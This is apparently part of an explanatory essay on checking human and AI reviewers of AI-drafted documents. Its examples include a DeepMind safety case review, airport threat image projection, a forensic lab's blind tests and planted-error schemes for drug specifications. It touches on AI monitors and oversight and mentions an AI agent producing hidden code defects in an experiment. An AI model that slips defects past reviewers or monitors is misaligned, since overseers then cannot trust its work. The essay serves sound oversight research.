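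The reviewers also objected that DeepMind hadn't specified what its oversight consisted of in practice. AI systems can produce more work than people can review, and many copies can fail in the same way at once. The people reviewing the work are subject to automation bias, tiredness from too many alerts, and time pressure. Some of these objections built on doubts that DeepMind itself had raised.

The method was slow, and some parts were less useful than others. Two reviewers formally weighed how strongly each piece of evidence supported the claims, and found the exercise instructive but its results "not directly useful". Closer contact with DeepMind would also have let the team reject the safety case early and ask for the missing information.

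Barrett and colleagues judged their review valuable, and the specific gaps they found support that judgment, but nobody knows what share of the safety case's flaws they caught. They also had no power over the model's release. Their paper is dated April 2026, ten months after the model card they used, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model.

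### Four kinds of independence

These reviewers were independent in different ways. Independence of pay means the reviewer doesn't lose money by refusing to approve. Independence of reporting line means nobody who wants the approval manages the reviewer. Independence of information means the reviewer can get the evidence without relying on the author's account of it, and can form a view before seeing the author's answer. Independence of reasoning means the reviewer wouldn't make the same mistakes as the author when looking at the same evidence.

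| Reviewer | Pay | Reporting line | Information | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ | Separate from BAE, but not from the client that wanted the work finished | Separate company, but it advised the project team | Lacking, because it relied on BAE's presentation | Lacking, if it shared the belief that the aircraft was safe |
| Second nurse in a primed check | Lacking, since one hospital employs both | Often lacking, especially for a junior nurse | Lacking | Lacking, once the nurse starts from a colleague's answer |
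| Second AI that reads the draft | No pay to lose, but its vendor may also sell the drafting tool | Lacking, if the draft's author writes its instructions | Lacking | Partly lacking, because models share errors |
| DeepMind's outside reviewers | Present, as far as their acknowledgements show | Present | Partly lacking, because DeepMind chose what to publish | Largely present |

How much each kind of independence matters depends on the case. Paying the second nurse from a different budget would achieve very little, because neither nurse gains from giving a child the wrong dose. Reporting lines can matter more. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which junior nurses hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check, partly because they feared seeming to question those colleagues' expertise. A drug company may have the same problem if the head of development requests an AI draft and a junior chemist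 has to review it.

For an AI reviewer, the closest equivalent to independence is having someone other than the employee who requested the draft control the reviewer's prompt. If that employee can rewrite the prompt, they can keep changing it until the objections disappear. The quality unit could control the prompt instead and keep a record of every run.

Independence of information is usually the easiest kind to improve, for example by asking the second chemist to propose a dissolution limit before seeing the draft. Similarly, asking QinetiQ to list the aircraft's main fire hazards from the reports would have revealed that it had not opened them.

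All of this might not help if both reviewers held the same false belief, such as the glycerin chemist's trust in suppliers' certificates. To detect a shared belief, the company would have to give both reviewers the same faulty documents and compare what each missed, because it can't find such a belief in a contract or an organisation chart.

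## Planted errors: how airport screening measures attention

Documents with known faults can show how many errors each reviewer catches, as well as which false beliefs reviewers share.

### What a run of approvals reveals

Suppose 2% of a company's AI drafts contain a serious error, and its reviewers never reject a sound draft. On average, a careful reviewer who catches 90% of the errors rejects 1.8 drafts in 100, while a careless one who catches 10% rejects 0.2. The chance of approving 100 drafts in a row is 16% for the careful reviewer (0.982¹⁰⁰) and 82% for the careless one (0.998¹⁰⁰). Such a run is a reason to look more closely, but careful reviewers will sometimes produce one too.

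Better drafts make the two reviewers harder to tell apart. If only 0.5% of drafts contain a serious error, the chances rise to 64% and 95%.

The company would learn far more by planting five errors. The careful reviewer has a 99% chance of finding at least three of them, compared with less than 1% for the careless one.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Better drafts may also lower the catch rate itself, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues drew attention to this effect in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar gap in a screening game, where players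 spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some of the misses seem to be hasty button presses by people used to answering "no". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to drifting attention.

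The effect is also hard to remove. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several remedies that failed in earlier experiments. Making people wait before they could answer didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. Searching a picture is different from reading a specification, but these failures suggest that a minimum reading time or a reminder about unopened pages may not fix a company's reviews.

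### False weapons in real bags

Airports have an extreme version of this problem, since almost no passenger carries a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software typically does this to 1 to 4% of bags, choosing the weapon and its position at random, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues.

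A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it. A projection changes only the image, so nothing has to be removed from the luggage afterwards. A screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the missed image, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005). The system records each projection as a hit or a miss.

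Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events, from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many projections a screener must see before their score reliably measures skill. With about 100 each, roughly 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences in skill, and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend a higher standard before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 80% took an average of 214 projections, and 90% took 481.

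As screeners improved and most found over 90% of the projections, the scores also could no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same weapons repeatedly.

To check whether TIP measures anything useful, Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. TIP is therefore a reasonable way to compare screeners or follow them over time, but it overstates how many real items they would find.

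One likely reason is that some projections look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes weapons that seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above a neatly packed laptop. Screeners in that study judged about a third of the images unrealistic.

Someone also has to collect the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, charts the share of airports that did not report TIP data between 2009 and 2014. GAO recommended that the Transportation Security Administration make airports submit complete results.

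### Whether planted targets improve detection

Becker and colleagues tested whether occasional planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. Students searched for a T or an O among similar-looking letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was.

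When the extra trials used both letters equally, students found more of both in the ordinary trials. When every extra trial used the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra trials, which may explain the difference.

If a company plants only wrong numbers in draft documents, its reviewers may get better at checking numbers but no better at noticing a missing test.

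Planted targets may not be the best remedy where a second person is available. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

Reviewing a specification is more like forensic work than baggage screening, because a forensic analyst may spend hours on a case before reporting a conclusion. The Houston Forensic Science Center has planted whole cases among its real ones since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff in a separate quality division invent a suspect, prepare evidence with a known answer and send it in through the police property room. They aim to make planted cases 5% of each section's monthly casework.

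By the end of 2018 analysts had completed 901 of these cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. Sometimes they noticed that the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer. In one case, the fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody using it would have put their hands. An analyst who spots a test gets a coffee-shop gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar. Analysts must explain how they recognised a test, so the quality staff can make the next one more convincing.

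"Satisfactory" did not always mean that the analyst reached the right answer. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, they called the result inconclusive, which the laboratory accepts when the evidence is poor. A drug company should likewise decide before the test whether a reviewer who writes "please confirm this limit with the laboratory" beside a planted error has caught it.

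The testers made mistakes too. They once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. A reviewer who disagrees with the answer key may be right, so a company should have a second expert check its planted documents.

The programme was still running in 2025, with annual targets for each section, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026).

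### Planted errors in AI output

The medical experiments with planted errors were one-off studies. Later studies have extended the method to other kinds of AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

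Reviewers may also misjudge how well they have done. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

Several groups now recommend planted errors as a routine control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests adding known-bad outputs and replays of past near misses to the queue of items awaiting approval. For a replay, experts first work out the right answer with plenty of time, and the organisation measures what reviewers catch under their normal workload. A company could extend this by giving reviewers who missed an error a second look without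 time pressure. Those who find it then probably need fewer documents to review, while those who still miss it probably lack the knowledge to recognise it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies report how many planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. It notes that US regulators already require comparable tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories. Researchers have tested some of the AI monitors this way, but as of November 2026 nobody had published such a test of the people who check what the monitors flag.

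### A version for drug specifications

A drug company can't put a false limit into a live GMP record and correct it later. The record would be deliberately inaccurate, which breaches data integrity, and someone might make or release a batch using it. The false content has to stay in a separate copy that nobody can approve for use. But if test copies appear in a different place from real drafts, reviewers will know they are tests.

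A company could solve both problems with a review area outside its official document system. Every AI draft would go there first, and reviewers would comment and recommend approval or rejection. Approval signatures would exist only in the official system, which test copies could not enter.

1. Two people in the quality unit who don't review these drafts take an AI draft for a fictional or discontinued product and plant an error. They write down the change and what a reviewer would have to notice, and another expert checks both.
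2. They give the copy a code that belongs to no current product. The official system accepts only codes on its list of current products, so it refuses the copy even if everyone has forgotten that it is a test.
3. The copy joins the ordinary queue. The employee named as its drafter knows about the test, because the reviewer may phone with a question. Houston likewise tells the police officer whose name is on a planted case.
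4. As soon as the reviewer submits a recommendation, the system reveals the test, shows the planted error and withdraws the copy.
5. Every week, someone who didn't make the copies checks that each one has come back. If one is missing, the company stops approving documents from that queue until it turns up.

Withdrawing the file isn't quite enough, because its contents can spread. A reviewer might paste a false limit into their notes, or the AI drafting tool might later use the test copy as a source. The company should keep test copies out of every collection that the tool can search. Houston similarly uses an internal list to keep DNA from its test cases out of the national database.

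In a firm with six products, everyone would recognise a fictional one. Such a firm could instead plant the error in a copy of a current draft and give the reviewer the clean version afterwards, as airports do with bags. The reviewer would need to read any restored passage, because if the planted error was a deleted test, they would never have seen that test. Using a current draft is riskier than using a fictional product, because a failure to remove the error would affect a real drug. Before anyone signs, a second person should compare the clean version with the original draft, using software that marks every difference.

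Either way, the firm should describe the tests in a written procedure and keep a truthful record of each one. An investigator who found a false specification could then see why it existed and confirm that it never took effect.

### What to plant

The best source of planted errors is the company's own drafting tool. Mistakes that reviewers or laboratories have already found in its drafts are realistic because the tool made them. The company can add others to cover failures that would be serious but haven't happened yet.

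| Kind of error | Example | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A glycerin specification with no test for diethylene glycol | Asking for the test, or naming the contaminant |
| Plausible wrong number | A dissolution limit of 75% when the source supports 85% | Disputing the limit and pointing to the source |
| Right number, wrong use | A safety limit given as the top of the operating range | Explaining that the two are different |
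| Irrelevant source | A real report about a different tablet | Noticing that the report doesn't apply |
| Missing work | A production record for a process nobody has validated | Asking for the validation report |

Given what Becker and colleagues found, a company should plant every kind of error it most wants reviewers to catch. Omissions should probably make up at least a third of the planted errors, because little on the page alerts reviewers to something missing.

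Planted errors can easily be too obvious. The AI models that Litvak tested on psychology papers immediately found nearly all of the first set of errors. To make the test harder, Litvak had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. A company can try its planted errors on a few experienced chemists and discard any that all of them find immediately.

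A reviewer could also reject a faulty draft for the wrong reason. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-written code. Its developers tested the system with 65 planted defects and 69 changes without defects, and examined its reasons for rejection. For one part of the system, 44 of 46 rejections named the planted defect, so it was partly luck that the other two were correct.

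A reviewer who rejects every draft will catch every planted error, so the company also needs to count how often reviewers object to correct limits.

### How many errors a company needs

A catch rate from a small test is very imprecise. Each result below is a 90% score, but the range of true catch rates that could plausibly have produced it narrows slowly as the test gets larger.

| Planted errors caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
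|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55 to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68 to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78 to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82 to 95% |

To claim with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches more than 95% of such errors, the company needs the reviewer to catch 59 out of 59 planted errors. Someone whose true rate is exactly 95% would do that only about 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 59). If the reviewer misses one, the company needs 93 planted errors in total to support the same claim. Even a reviewer who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of finding all 59.

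These figures assume that each error is an independent test. Putting five errors in each of four documents takes less work than preparing 20 documents, but a tired reviewer may miss all five in one document. If results within a document have a correlation of 0.3, the 20 errors provide about as much information as nine independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3)).

A small firm that approves 40 specifications a year and adds test copies at Houston's rate of 5% would plant two a year. At one error per copy, planting 59 errors would take about 30 years, so the firm can't realistically prove that a reviewer is excellent. But it can find out fairly quickly whether a reviewer is catching almost nothing. A reviewer who misses all of the first five planted errors is very unlikely to have a catch rate above 50%, because someone who catches half of errors would miss all five only 3% of the time.

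The firm could collect those five results in one afternoon by giving the reviewer a set of short drafts and telling them that some contain errors. But Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which US crime laboratories missed findings and reported false ones more often on blind samples than on declared ones. A good score in an open test is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer does well in everyday reviews, though a bad score is still a serious cause for concern.

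A small firm could also combine the results of all its reviewers to get a better estimate for the department, although one reviewer's very good results could hide another's very bad ones. Several firms could share test documents to spread the cost of writing them. Houston's experience suggests that a full blind programme needs at least two full-time staff, which is more than many small firms could afford.

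### Objections to planted errors

A company can use its reviewers' catch rate on planted errors to estimate how many real errors got through, but the estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to find than real ones, as they may be. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and find 12 real ones in a year. If real errors are equally easy to find, there were about 15, and three got through. If reviewers catch only 40% of real errors, there were about 30, and 18 got through. The company should treat the estimate of three as a minimum and use the catch rate mainly for comparisons, such as whether reviewers do worse at the end of a long queue.

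Reviewers may also start hunting for the planted errors. This is harmless if they search by checking the sources and the list of required tests, since that is how they would find real errors, but it is a problem if they look for signs of a test instead, such as an unfamiliar product code. A chemist who finds the planted error may also stop looking. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in airport screening, where a screener who learns that a bag contains no projected weapon may wrongly assume it is safe. Some test copies should therefore contain two planted errors.

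Frequent tests can change the behaviour the company is trying to measure. If 2% of real drafts contain a serious error and test copies make up 5% of the queue, about 7% of the documents reviewers see will contain an error. Reviewers may pay more attention than they would at 2%. This helps while the tests continue, but the company can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same if it stops them.

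The effect on trust may be the hardest to manage. A reviewer who spends a day on a fictional drug may understandably feel tricked. Hundl and colleagues consider managers' support and analysts' involvement essential to Houston's programme. A drug company should tell reviewers that the tests exist, but not which documents are tests, and count the extra hours as part of their workload.

An organization that plants errors also shouldn't punish reviewers for a few misses. Airports need hundreds of results before they can fairly use a score to make decisions about an individual, and a chemist may never review that many planted errors. A reviewer who misses three out of five may be careless or just unlucky. The sensible response is to ask what happened, check whether the queue was too long, and give the reviewer more tests.
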